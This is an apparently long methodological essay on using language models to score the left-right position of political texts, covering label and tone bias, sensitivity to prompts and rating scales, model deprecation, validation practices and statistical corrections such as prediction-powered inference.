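The largest effects come from an experiment on agreement. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 subjects. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0% to 100%. Each statement appeared under ten conditions, either with no source or with one such as "a person from China", which produced 192,000 ratings.

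When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. In one extreme example, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese speaker should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with an argument for universal healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the speaker was American.

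A model could disagree with a statement and still place it correctly on the left-right scale. But the explanations show how a label can distort a platform's score. A scorer that reads a carbon tax under a Republican label might judge how odd the combination is instead of what the platform proposes. Naming a language model as the source had a much smaller effect, less than one point on average for each of the four models. Telling the scorer that a platform is machine-written may do little harm, but this information is easy to leave out.

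### Tone

Tone is harder to separate from ideology than a label is, because political writers often express their positions through tone. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, examined 1,265 news articles that experts at AllSides, a company that rates media bias, had labelled left, centre or right. Llama 3.3 rated how positive each article was about its subjects. The study then tested whether this sentiment influenced the experts' labels and those of three language models.

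Across nine groups of topics, sentiment had no significant effect on the labels from the experts or from Llama. It significantly affected GPT-4o mini's labels in one group and a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini's labels in three. On a scale where left is 0, centre 1 and right 2, the average effects were at most 0.023 for a full point of sentiment. The effect was larger in a subgroup of 335 articles on foreign affairs, where sentiment that was 0.3 points more positive moved the fine-tuned model's label about 0.11 to the left.

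The fine-tuned model also matched the experts best, with an F1 score of 0.72 compared with 0.50 before fine-tuning. An accuracy check would therefore have favoured the model with the most signs of relying on tone. But the evidence for this reliance is weak, because nine groups and four sets of labels make 36 tests, of which about two would be significant by chance, and Chatterjee found four. The study also used unedited articles, so something else correlated with sentiment may explain the effects.

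Desai and colleagues suggest a more direct check in an example about how safe people feel in their neighbourhood. A researcher can test the model on posts that are negative about the neighbourhood but raise no safety concerns. Similarly, an angry text about an issue the parties don't disagree on, such as potholes, should score near 0 on the left-right scale.

### Editing generated platforms

Generated platforms suit this kind of experiment because researchers can produce as many as they need and edit them freely. One design would take a left-wing and a right-wing platform on each of the 18 issues, 36 in all, and make eight edited versions of each, two of which would involve the party name. A model would score the original and every edited version ten times, each in a new conversation, for 3,240 scores in total. The prompt and the scale must stay the same, because changing them would alter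 the instrument rather than the text. The table uses the left-wing climate platform that O'Hagan and Schein print, which GPT-4 Turbo scored at -7.0.

| Edit | Example | What should happen | What would count against the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party name | Begin with "As a Republican" or "As a Democrat" | No change | The two labels lead to different scores |
| Stock phrases | Shorten "comprehensive climate action plan" to "climate plan" | No change | The score moves towards the centre |
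| Paraphrase | New sentences, same policies | No change | Paraphrases differ more than repeated scores of the original |
| Length | Same policies in half as many words | No change | Longer versions score further from the centre |
| Tone | Same policies, but angry | No change | The angry version scores further left |
| One policy reversed | Rule out a carbon price instead of setting one | A move to the right | No move, or a smaller one than a new label or tone causes |
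| All policies reversed | Same style, but for fossil fuels and against regulation | A score on the right | The score stays on the left |

None of the four printed platforms names a party, so adding party names would be a more informative test than removing them. The researchers should test every platform with each label, since "Democrat" may not change a left-wing platform's score while "Republican" may shift it by several points.

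Stock phrases need more care. *Framing the Narrative* found that contested terms in a prompt changed the stance of models' answers even when the content stayed the same, by 0.25 to 0.36 points in the written answers of three closed-source models. This result is about what models write, not how they score, but it suggests that models treat loaded terms as political information. Some phrases do carry such information. In a trade platform, "race to the bottom" is a reason for demanding labour standards, and platforms from opposite sides may reject the same agreement for different reasons. If a study defines ideology as policy alone, removing the reasons should not change the score. If its definition includes reasons, the editor should keep them and remove only the familiar wording.

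A model asked to make a platform angrier may also make its policies more radical, and one asked for a paraphrase may drop a demand. A person who doesn't know the scores should compare the policies in both versions to catch such changes. A different model from the scorer should do the rewriting, because the scorer's own paraphrases may drift towards wording it associates with a given position.

An average shift can hide an effect of tone. Suppose an angry tone moves the scores of left-wing platforms from -5 to -7 and those of right-wing platforms from 5 to 7. With equal numbers of each, the average shift is 0, although every platform now scores 2 points further from the centre. The researchers should therefore also measure the shift away from the centre.

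They should also decide in advance how large an average shift they will tolerate. If the effect of an edit varies between platforms with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 36 platforms has a standard error of about 0.17 and a 95% interval of roughly ±0.33. With a tolerance of half a point, an average shift of 0.1 would pass, because the whole interval lies within the limit. A shift of 0.3 would be inconclusive, and a shift of 1.0 would fail.

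The researchers can judge the effects of other edits by comparing them with the effect of reversing a policy. If reversing the carbon price moves the score by 1 point and swapping the party label moves it by 1.5, the label affects the score more than one of the platform's main policies does. A tone effect of 0.2 would be a minor flaw. The researchers could also reverse the climate platform's four main policies one after another, scoring the platform before the first change and after each one. Scores of -7, -4, -1, 2 and 5 would show that the model takes each policy into account. Scores of -7, -7, -7, -6 and 5 would suggest that it classifies the text by the side it resembles and gives it that side's usual score. Platforms with only some policies reversed are especially useful for this test because they combine positions that rarely appear together in the model's training data.

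## Stability across prompts, rating scales and models

A score depends on the platform and on the researcher's choice of prompt wording, anchors and their order, range of numbers, way of asking for the score, temperature and model. Together these choices make up the measuring instrument, and each has reasonable alternatives.

| Choice | In O'Hagan and Schein's work | A reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|
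| Wording | "Left" and "right" without definitions | A written definition of each |
| Anchors | A list of politicians with scores | A left-wing text and a right-wing text |
| Order | One list of politicians, reused for every platform | Many lists, each in a different order |
| Number scale | The range that the list implies, roughly -10 to +10 | Whole numbers from 1 to 9 |
| Way of asking | A score for one platform at a time | Which of two platforms is further right? |
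| Temperature | 0.2 for the senators | 1, with an average over many replies |
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo for the platforms | A newer model, or one that researchers can store |

Scores must be reliable to be valid. If two reasonable versions of the instrument score the same platform at -2 and -6, we can't tell from either score where the platform stands, because the result depends as much on the arbitrary choice of version as on the text.

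A simple model helps to separate harmless instability from the serious kind. Let $t_i$ be the position of platform $i$, and let $y_{ic}$ be its score under a set of choices $c$:

$$y_{ic} = a_c + b_c\,t_i + e_{ic}$$

Here $a_c$ shifts all the scores by the same amount, so it doesn't change the differences between platforms. The factor $b_c$ stretches or shrinks those differences, and $e_{ic}$ is a disturbance that differs from platform to platform. As long as $b_c$ is positive, only the disturbances can reverse the order of the platforms. If they have a standard deviation of 1 point and $b_c$ is 1, two platforms 4 points apart swap places in about one in 400 comparisons, and two platforms 1 point apart in about one in four.

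Prompt wording can matter even when it has nothing to do with politics. O'Hagan and Schein had to tell GPT-3.5 Turbo that the task was subjective, that the scores were only for research, and that it should do its best, because without these phrases it often refused to score the senators. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, found that a prompt's length and detail, the order of its categories and the role it assigns to the model can all affect the output. They also note that researchers rarely report every prompt they tried, which leaves room for honest mistakes and selective reporting. They propose a standard script for prompts.

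### The order of the list

O'Hagan and Schein's prompt for scoring the senators asked for negative scores on the left and positive scores on the right, but gave no range. Slight changes to the prompt, such as a different order of names, could change the range, so the scores sometimes ran from -5 to +5 and sometimes from -10 to +10. The temperature was low, so random sampling was probably not the main cause.

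The order of names in a list affects their scores because each score becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one. If the list opens with Bernie Sanders and he gets a -10, the other scores will probably spread over a wide range. If he gets a -5, they will probably be closer to 0.

O'Hagan and Schein therefore averaged the scores over 1,000 shuffled lists, after standardising each run with its own mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$:

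$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{s}$$

If three senators score -8, 0 and 8 in one run and -4, 0 and 4 in another, standardising turns both sets of scores into -1.22, 0 and 1.22. A third run with scores of -6, 2 and 10 gives the same result. Standardising thus removes both $a_c$ and $b_c$. Zero then means the average score on the list, not the political centre, so adding ten far-right politicians would move everyone else to the left.

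Averaging over runs with the names shuffled reduces the remaining variation. If a senator's standardised score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.01. But this standard error accounts only for the order of the names. A differently worded prompt or another model could change the average by much more.

The platform experiment used neither safeguard. Every prompt contained the same list, and Donald Trump's 7.5 on it is far too large to be a standardised score. The results therefore depend on a single run. If that run had used a range from -5 to +5, Joe Donnelly might have been at -1.25 instead of -2.5, and an equally good round trip would have had errors about half as large in points, so the errors are only meaningful relative to the range of the list. A more robust version would repeat the round trip with, say, ten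 lists from different shuffles and report the slope and the error for each.

The tweet experiment had a similar weakness, because each prompt included the previous five tweets and their scores. A mildly conservative tweet might be scored as moderate after five extreme tweets and as partisan after five nonpolitical ones. Scoring the same tweets in a new order would show how much the order affects the scores.

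### Sixteen versions of one rating scale

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* tests the number scale on its own. Jo and colleagues gave five models (GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash) the same texts with 16 different scales. The scales combined three design elements:

- **Format:** any number in the range, or whole numbers only.
- **Range:** 3, 5, 11 or 21 points.
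- **Sign:** centred on 0, such as -5 to +5, or without negative numbers, such as 0 to 10.

For political leaning, the models scored 1,700 sentences from eight American news outlets. They also scored the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. To compare the scales, the researchers converted every score $r$ to a number between 0 and 1:

$$u_{i,s} = \frac{r_{i,s} - \text{min}_s}{\text{max}_s - \text{min}_s}$$

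They then compared pairs of scales, $s$ and $t$, that differed in only one element. *Numerical sensitivity* is how far the average text moves:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|u_{i,s} - u_{i,t}\right|$$

*Semantic sensitivity* is the share of texts that change category, where $g$ sorts the converted scores into left (below 1/3), centre, and right (above 2/3):

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[g(u_{i,s}) \neq g(u_{i,t})\right]$$

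The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 if the categories differ and 0 if they match. Here is an invented example with four texts:

| Text | Score from -5 to +5 | Score from -10 to +10 | Converted scores | Movement | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0.70 and 0.65 | 0.05 | Right, then centre |
| B | -4 | -5 | 0.10 and 0.25 | 0.15 | Left both times |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | Centre both times |
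| D | 5 | 8 | 1.00 and 0.90 | 0.10 | Right both times |

The numerical sensitivity is 0.075 and the semantic sensitivity is 25%. Text A's score changes less than B's or D's, but A is the only text to change category, because its score started close to a boundary.

In the real data, the three elements had similar effects. These are averages over all models and all three tasks:

| Element changed | Average movement | Texts that changed category |
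|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Ratings of political leaning were more stable than these averages suggest. Between 13% and 15% of the political sentences changed category, compared with 29% to 40% of the comments rated for toxicity and 8% to 10% of the film reviews.

A shift of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 equals 2 points on a scale from -10 to +10, four times the half-point miss in O'Hagan and Schein's trade example. If the -10 to +10 scale were split into equal thirds, the boundary between left and centre would be at about -3.3. A moderate Democrat's platform is near that boundary, so a small shift could change its category.

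Rounding explains part of the movement in scores. A scale of -1, 0 and 1 forces every score to 0, 0.5 or 1 after rescaling. If scores were spread evenly, this rounding would move them by 0.125 on average, and the measured effect of switching to whole numbers on a 3-point scale was 0.146. On a 21-point scale, rounding would explain only about 0.013, but the measured effect was 0.078. Some of the remainder is probably random, because the models sampled their replies and the formulas include that scatter in the effect of the scale. Asking the models twice on the same scale would measure this scatter.

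The effect of changing the rating scale was almost the same with a detailed rubric as without one. The rubric described left-wing and right-wing evidence for five dimensions, such as economic policy and social values, and the model rated each sentence on all five before giving an overall score. More reasoning before the answer reduced the effect only slightly.

This suggests that the instability comes more from how models turn a judgement into a number than from vague criteria. It fits an earlier finding by O'Hagan and Schein, who reduced the scatter in "libertarian/authoritarian" scores by explaining the scale. An explanation can specify the intended dimension without specifying how extreme a -4 is. Anchors might do that, but Jo and colleagues did not include scored examples, so it remains untested whether a list of senators makes scores less sensitive to the scale.

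They also compared the political scores with labels, and agreement (F1) averaged 0.58 on 3-point whole-number scales and 0.48 on 21-point ones. For any one model and prompt, the best and worst of the 16 scales differed by 0.09 to 0.23, so researchers who try many scales and report the best one will overstate their accuracy. However, the labels record the slant of the news outlet, not of the sentence, so they are a weak basis for choosing a scale.

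### Direct scores, comparisons and weighted averages

Researchers can also change how they ask for a score without changing the scale. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of getting a score. The models judged how fearful 334 survey answers about immigration were, how negative 935 campaign advertisements were, and how much the speakers were grandstanding in 3,499 statements from congressional hearings. All three qualities are matters of degree in political text, though none is left-right position.

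When models score one text at a time, they tend to reuse a few numbers, a pattern known as *heaping*. On a scale from 1 to 9, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. The training text may be one cause, because people prefer round numbers. In one large collection of such text, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent". The scores for O'Hagan and Schein's platforms also show signs of heaping, since every score they print from that experiment is a multiple of 0.5. The half-point miss on trade may therefore be the smallest the model could make.

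A *probability-weighted score* uses more of what the model computes. Instead of taking the number that the model writes, the researcher reads off the probability of every number on the scale and averages them:

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{9} P(k)\,k}{\sum_{k=1}^{9} P(k)}$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "3", 0.3 to "4" and 0.05 to "5", with the other 0.05 on words that are not scores. It will usually answer 3, but the weighted score is 3.25/0.95, or 3.42. The weighted score therefore distinguishes this text from one for which the model puts nearly all the probability on 3.

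In the third method, the language model picks the more extreme of two texts, and the Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into a scale. Licht and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, because language models can favour whichever text comes first. The reference scores came from human comparisons of the same kind. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, with five scored examples in the prompt. *Rank correlation* measures agreement on the order of the texts. The error is the root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight.

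| Texts | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, weighted scores | Error, comparisons | Error, weighted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration answers | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Hearing statements | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Comparisons did better than plain direct scores overall, but weighted scores ordered the texts as well as or better than comparisons did. People, by contrast, are usually found to be more reliable when they compare texts. For this model, comparisons gave scores closer to the reference for two of the three kinds of text, perhaps partly because the reference scores also came from a Bradley-Terry model.

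A single model can also rank texts well but measure the distances between them poorly. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the advertisements about as well as Qwen, but its scores bunched around three values and its errors were larger. It gave its first choice so much of the probability that weighting barely smoothed the scores. It would be adequate for finding the more negative of two advertisements, but not for measuring how much more negative it is.

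All of these methods would need changes to work for the round trip. Licht and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 9 because some models split a two-digit number into two tokens, and a score such as -2.5 takes several. Commercial services also return only a few of the probabilities. With GPT-4o, at least one number on the scale was usually missing from the 20 most likely tokens that OpenAI's service returned.

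Averaging many replies to the same prompt is a substitute for the weighted score. At a temperature of 1, the average approaches that score, 3.42 in the example. At 0.2, the model answers 3 about 97% of the time and the average is 3.03, so a low temperature makes scores more stable by discarding most of the model's uncertainty. Averaging full replies also suits prompts that ask for reasoning first, because the probabilities of other scores may be close to zero once the model has argued for a particular one.

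Pairwise comparisons only place texts relative to one another, so they can't return a score such as -2.5. They can still test whether the model judges the platform with the higher requested score to be further right. With ten platforms on each of 18 issues, comparing every pair within an issue in both orders takes 1,620 queries, while scoring each platform once takes 180.

### Scored examples and reference texts

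Anchors define what the scores mean but don't necessarily make them accurate. In Licht and colleagues' experiment, five scored examples raised the rank correlation of a small Qwen model on the immigration answers from 0.63 to 0.81 and cut its error from 0.40 to 0.26. For Llama 3.1 8B on the hearing statements, the examples raised the rank correlation only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.61, and more than doubled the error, from 0.16 to 0.39. Choosing examples to mark particular points on the scale did not consistently beat choosing them at random.

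The list of senators might likewise help the model put platforms in order but leave the distances between them wrong. Scored platforms would be closer to the examples in this experiment than scored people are, but someone would have to supply the scores, and any error in those scores would become part of the scale.

Reference texts can anchor a rating scale without numerical examples. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the left-wing and right-wing texts that anchor the five-point scale. The researchers told it to act as an activist for one side while appearing neutral. They had first tested four models as writers, using another model to judge whether the two texts in each pair differed. For GPT-5.5, 55% of the pairs were hard or impossible to tell apart. For the other three models, between 97.6% and 100% of the pairs were usable.

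This check does not establish that the two texts are equally far from the centre. Suppose the left-wing text is at -6 and the right-wing one at +2. A centrist answer is then three quarters of the way from left to right, so it scores 4 out of 5 and looks right-leaning. Human readers could place the reference texts first, which takes far fewer ratings than placing every answer.

### When the model changes

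A company can withdraw a model even if researchers have kept their prompts. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it can retire preview versions with two weeks' notice. It plans to shut down two versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Many of the studies described so far used GPT-4o.

A model's name may not identify the version used. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user points out that "gpt-4-turbo" is an alias for a version dated 9 April 2024. O'Hagan and Schein last revised their paper on the same date, so their platforms probably came from an earlier preview version, which the paper doesn't specify.

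*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) scores manifestos from the 2024 European elections by giving the same prompt and text to several models, each fixed to a dated version. Where the models disagree, it treats the manifesto's position as uncertain.

Fixing the model version does not guarantee identical results. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks with the same models over several months, and that the results varied enough to affect statistical significance. The exception was a Llama model run on the researchers' own computers, whose results varied less than those of human crowd workers. This favours *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download and store. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object to one part of the comparison because it used several different models but only one pool of workers, and different pools might also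 disagree.

If a closed model is no longer available, a researcher may be able to switch to an open-weight one. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) reports that each closed model it tested had at least one open-weight replacement with no statistically detectable difference in performance. But two models that each label 80% of texts correctly as left or right could still disagree on up to 40% of them, if their mistakes fall on different texts. A study's average accuracy could therefore stay the same after the switch while many of its individual scores change.

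The consistency-training study shows which findings can hold when the scorer changes. It trained a model based on Qwen3-14B to treat left-wing and right-wing topics alike, and compared that model's answers with those of the untrained version and six models from major developers. Four judge models rated the same answers for consistency on a scale from 0 to 100%.

| Judge | Trained model | Best of the six others |
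|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.3% | GPT-5.5 (57.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | DeepSeek V4 Pro (52.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | Mistral Medium 3.5 (59.1%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.2% | DeepSeek V4 Pro (49.8%) |

Only first and last place stayed the same across judges, although the paper describes the ranking as preserved. The trained model always won by at least 16 points, and its untrained version always came last. Three different models took second place, because the gaps there were often less than a point. The winner's score varied by 12 points across judges. These ratings measure even-handedness, not left-right position, but the pattern matches the predictions of the model at the start of this section that large differences keep their order, small ones may not, and exact values depend on the instrument.

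O'Hagan and Schein also got comparable Senate scores from text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the scores' correlation with DW-NOMINATE rose slightly with each newer model. Because the researchers had standardised the scores, these results show that the models agreed on the order and relative spacing of the senators, but not that they would give a platform the same raw score, such as -2.5.

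To keep exact scores comparable, researchers can have the old and new models score the same texts before the old one becomes unavailable. Suppose platforms that the old model scored at -6, -2, 2 and 6 get -4, -1, 2 and 5 from the new one. The new score is then 0.5 plus 0.75 times the old one, so a researcher can convert any later score to the old model's scale by subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.75. Real scores will scatter around this line, and the wider the scatter, the less reliable the conversion is for a single platform. The conversion also carries over any errors in the old scores.

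A new model can replace the writer of the generated platforms, the scorer or both. If both are replaced and the results of a round trip change, the cause could be either replacement or both. Scoring the original platforms with the new model separates the two effects, but this requires the original texts. Researchers should therefore publish every generated text along with the prompts, the list of anchors and the dated name of the model.

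## How published studies validate, and how to correct scoring errors

Most published studies run only one or two of the checks described so far. Desai and colleagues searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading social science journals between 2022 and September 2025, and found 27 in which researchers prompted a language model to measure a social concept. These papers contain 50 measurement tasks, nearly all of which involve labelling or scoring data.

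| What the researchers did | Tasks (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Reported no validation | 8 |
| Tested one kind of validity | 28 |
| Tested more than one kind | 14 |
| Tested convergent validity, alone or with other kinds | 39 (38 in the paper's chart) |
| Used only a word or short phrase for the concept | 29 |
| Explained how they turned the model's reply into a number or category | 6 |

One paper used a model to label headlines for four concepts but checked the labels only for the concept closest to its main question. Another study compared a model's labels with human labels on 50 of 68,000 posts.

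The survey counts only the checks that papers report, so some researchers may have run others. Even so, O'Hagan and Schein tested more kinds of validity than most of these studies did. They tested the generated platforms much less thoroughly, using only a few printed examples and the round trip.

Desai and colleagues warn that new measures can inherit the mistakes of older ones. This applies to the many tasks with only a convergent check, because a comparison with an older measure takes its definition of the concept for granted. For example, the Manifesto Project's right-left index, RILE, moves towards zero whenever a party adds neutral statements to its programme, so a near-perfect correlation with RILE would suggest that a scorer has the same flaw. In eight of the surveyed tasks, researchers compared the model with an off-the-shelf tool, such as a program that counts words from preset lists.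 In six of those, they had not checked the tool on their own kind of text. Agreement with human ratings or votes is still among the best evidence available, and Desai and colleagues want researchers to add other tests.

### Whether to define left and right

The survey's other main criticism is that researchers leave concepts undefined, as O'Hagan and Schein deliberately did with "left" and "right". They argue that speakers reach a rough shared meaning by giving examples and rephrasing, and that any definition introduces new terms that also need defining. A language model can often work out the intended meaning from context, since a request in American English about American senators suggests the liberal-conservative sense. They add that statistical scaling doesn't avoid the problem, because a model like DW-NOMINATE also defines ideology, but does so in its assumptions, where the definition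 is harder to see.

Desai and colleagues reply that human coders have a safeguard that models lack, because they may share a discipline, meet to discuss hard cases and ask what the researcher meant. In *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith make the same point with four established codebooks, the written rules that coders follow. The codebooks differ on whether a protest can be violent, how many people it needs and whether a strike counts. A human coder would ask about such cases, but a language model just returns a plausible label.

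Writing a definition down doesn't settle whether to put it in the prompt. Desai and colleagues say that it need not always go there, because its main purpose is to give researchers something to check the scores against. They cite a finding by Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, that definitions can lower a model's performance. The result is narrower than it sounds. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, sorted reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories, and *Codebook LLMs* gives its F1 score for different prompts:

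| Prompt | F1 |
|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.29 |
| Names and one-sentence definitions | 0.20 |
| Full codebook, with clarifications, examples and a reminder of the answer format | 0.53 |

The short definitions hurt performance, but the full codebook helped a lot. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on classifying what one political actor did to another. Richer instructions raised their average F1 from 0.457 to 0.633 across 15 categories, but only from 0.893 to 0.914 with two categories, cooperation and conflict. By analogy, a definition may help a model little in telling left from right, but more in placing platforms on the same side relative to each other.

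*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT 5.4, on messages from economics experiments. Detailed codebooks helped the larger models most when the concept was technical, such as levels of strategic reasoning. The codebooks mattered less for recognising promises, a familiar idea, and could hurt small models. The researchers scored only messages on which two human coders agreed, so the results may not hold for harder cases.

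A better score also doesn't prove that the model follows the definition. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in their richest codebook without changing the content, 21.2% of the answers changed. Halterman and Keith added a rule that a category did not apply to any text that mentioned an elephant, and the two models they tested often failed to apply the rule correctly.

Left and right are familiar concepts, so a current large language model can usually interpret them without a definition. But it has no access to a particular researcher's decisions about disputed cases, such as whether high tariffs are left-wing, right-wing or neither. Those decisions belong in a written definition, and a short pilot can show whether adding the definition to the prompt improves the model's agreement with people who have read it.

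### What scoring errors do to a later analysis

Researchers usually score texts in order to analyse the scores, for example to compare two chatbots. Different errors distort that analysis in different ways:

- A constant lean leaves the differences between groups alone, while compression shrinks them.
- Random error makes averages less precise. It does more harm when the score is used to predict something else, such as voters' approval of a platform. If the scores have a reliability of 0.8, the estimated slope will on average be 20% too flat.
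- Errors related to something else in the analysis can produce a difference that does not exist.

The last kind of error is the most dangerous. Suppose two chatbots write equally left-wing platforms, averaging -1, but the scorer places long texts 1 point too far left. If 20% of chatbot A's platforms and 80% of chatbot B's are long, their average scores will be -1.2 and -1.8. With 1,000 platforms from each and a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of the difference is 0.18, so the false gap of 0.6 looks highly significant. Adding more platforms would shrink the standard error but not the gap, so the false result would look even more significant.

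This can happen even when the labels are highly accurate. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression in which the labels were 90% accurate. The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 40% of the simulations.

Ordinary standard errors also ignore the researcher's choice of prompt and model, as Messing (2026) shows in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. A simplified version of his calculation is

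$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average score}) = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{C}$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the scores across the $N$ texts, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation between versions of the scoring procedure, and $C$ is the number of versions the researcher uses. With 1,000 platforms and $\sigma_t$ = 4, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.13. If $\sigma_c$ = 0.5 across reasonable versions of the procedure, the true standard error with one version is 0.52, and adding platforms cannot bring it below 0.5. Averaging over five versions reduces it to 0.26.

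In Messing's applications to safety and ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. He also used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. Intervals based on a single model and prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but coverage fell to 78% with 2,000 because the intervals narrowed around a slightly wrong value. He cites Baumann and colleagues' re-evaluation of published work, in which changing the model or prompt led to wrong conclusions for 31% of the hypotheses.

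Averaging can't remove a lean that all the versions share. Messing says that his method measures reliability and that judging correctness requires outside data.

### Correcting an average with a few human ratings

A small set of human ratings can supply that outside data. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*. It uses the model's scores for a large set of texts and subtracts the scorer's average error, estimated from a smaller set that people have also rated. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the corrected mean as

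$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_j) - y_j\bigr)$$

where $f$ is the model's score, $\tilde x_i$ are the $N$ texts with only a model score, and $x_j$ are the $n$ texts that also have a human rating $y_j$. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{f-y}^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the model's scores and $\sigma_{f-y}$ that of the differences between model and human.

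Suppose a researcher has 1,000 generated platforms with a mean model score of -1.2 and a standard deviation of 4. The researcher generates another 100 in the same way, and both the model and a panel of people score them. The human ratings are on average 0.7 higher than the model's scores, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The average error, model minus human, is therefore -0.7, and the corrected mean is

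$$-1.2 - (-0.7) = -0.5$$

Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{1000} + \frac{1.5^2}{100}} = \sqrt{0.016 + 0.0225} \approx 0.20$$

The table compares this with the alternatives, assuming that the 100 human ratings average -0.3 and have a standard deviation of 4.

| Method | Mean | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores only | -1.2 | 0.13 | -1.45 to -0.95 |
| Human ratings only | -0.3 | 0.40 | -1.08 to 0.48 |
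| Corrected | -0.5 | 0.20 | -0.88 to -0.12 |

The model's scores give the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value. The human ratings alone are too few to show which side of zero the average is on. The corrected mean is about as precise as a mean of 416 human ratings, but uses only 100. The correction also removes a lean specific to one prompt, provided the same prompt scored both sets.

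Researchers can use the formula to decide how many ratings to collect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers this question in general. To reach a standard error of 0.15 in this example, they would need 347 rated platforms, compared with 712 if they used human ratings alone.

The gain depends on how well the model agrees with people about the texts. Suppose all the platforms come from one party, so that the model's scores, the human ratings and the differences between them each have a standard deviation of 1.5. The corrected standard error is then 0.157, slightly larger than the 0.150 from the 100 human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the model's scores by how useful they are, so that poor scores count for little. Desai and colleagues caution that the improvement from such corrections tends to be small and is not guaranteed in any particular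 case.

### Correcting a regression

*Design-based supervised learning*, the method of Egami and colleagues, applies the same idea to regressions. It suits studies in which people rate some of the texts in a fixed collection. The researcher chooses the texts at random, with known probabilities, and calculates a corrected value for every text:

$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat g_i)$$

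Here $\hat g_i$ is a prediction of the human rating, based on the model's score and anything else known about the text. $R_i$ is 1 if people rated the text and 0 if they didn't, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the researcher chooses the text for rating.

Suppose the prediction for a platform is -3, people would rate it -2, and it has a 10% chance of being chosen for human rating. If it isn't chosen, its corrected value is -3. If it is, the corrected value is -3 + 10 × 1 = 7, even though the platform is left-wing. On average, the value is 0.9 × (-3) + 0.1 × 7 = -2, which is the human rating. The corrected values don't describe single platforms well, but they work in a regression because the errors cancel out over many texts.

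The probabilities need not be equal, as long as every platform has some chance of selection. A researcher who cares most about moderates could have people rate half of the platforms near the centre and 5% of the others. In the example of the two chatbots, the corrected values would remove the false gap, because the human ratings would show that the scorer places long texts too far left.

### What the corrections assume

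Neither method requires the model's scores to be accurate. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, poor scores cost precision and leave the result valid. The requirements concern the human ratings and the way researchers collect them:

- **The rated texts must represent the rest.** If people rate only climate platforms, the correction for trade platforms is a guess. Prediction-powered inference in its basic form assumes that both sets are random samples from the same population.
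- **The scorer must not have learned from the same ratings.** A researcher who rewrites the prompt until it matches 100 human ratings can't then use those ratings to estimate its error, because the error will look smaller than it is.
- **The human ratings must be right on average.** Random disagreement among raters only adds noise. If the panel as a whole leans 1 point to the right, so does the corrected mean.

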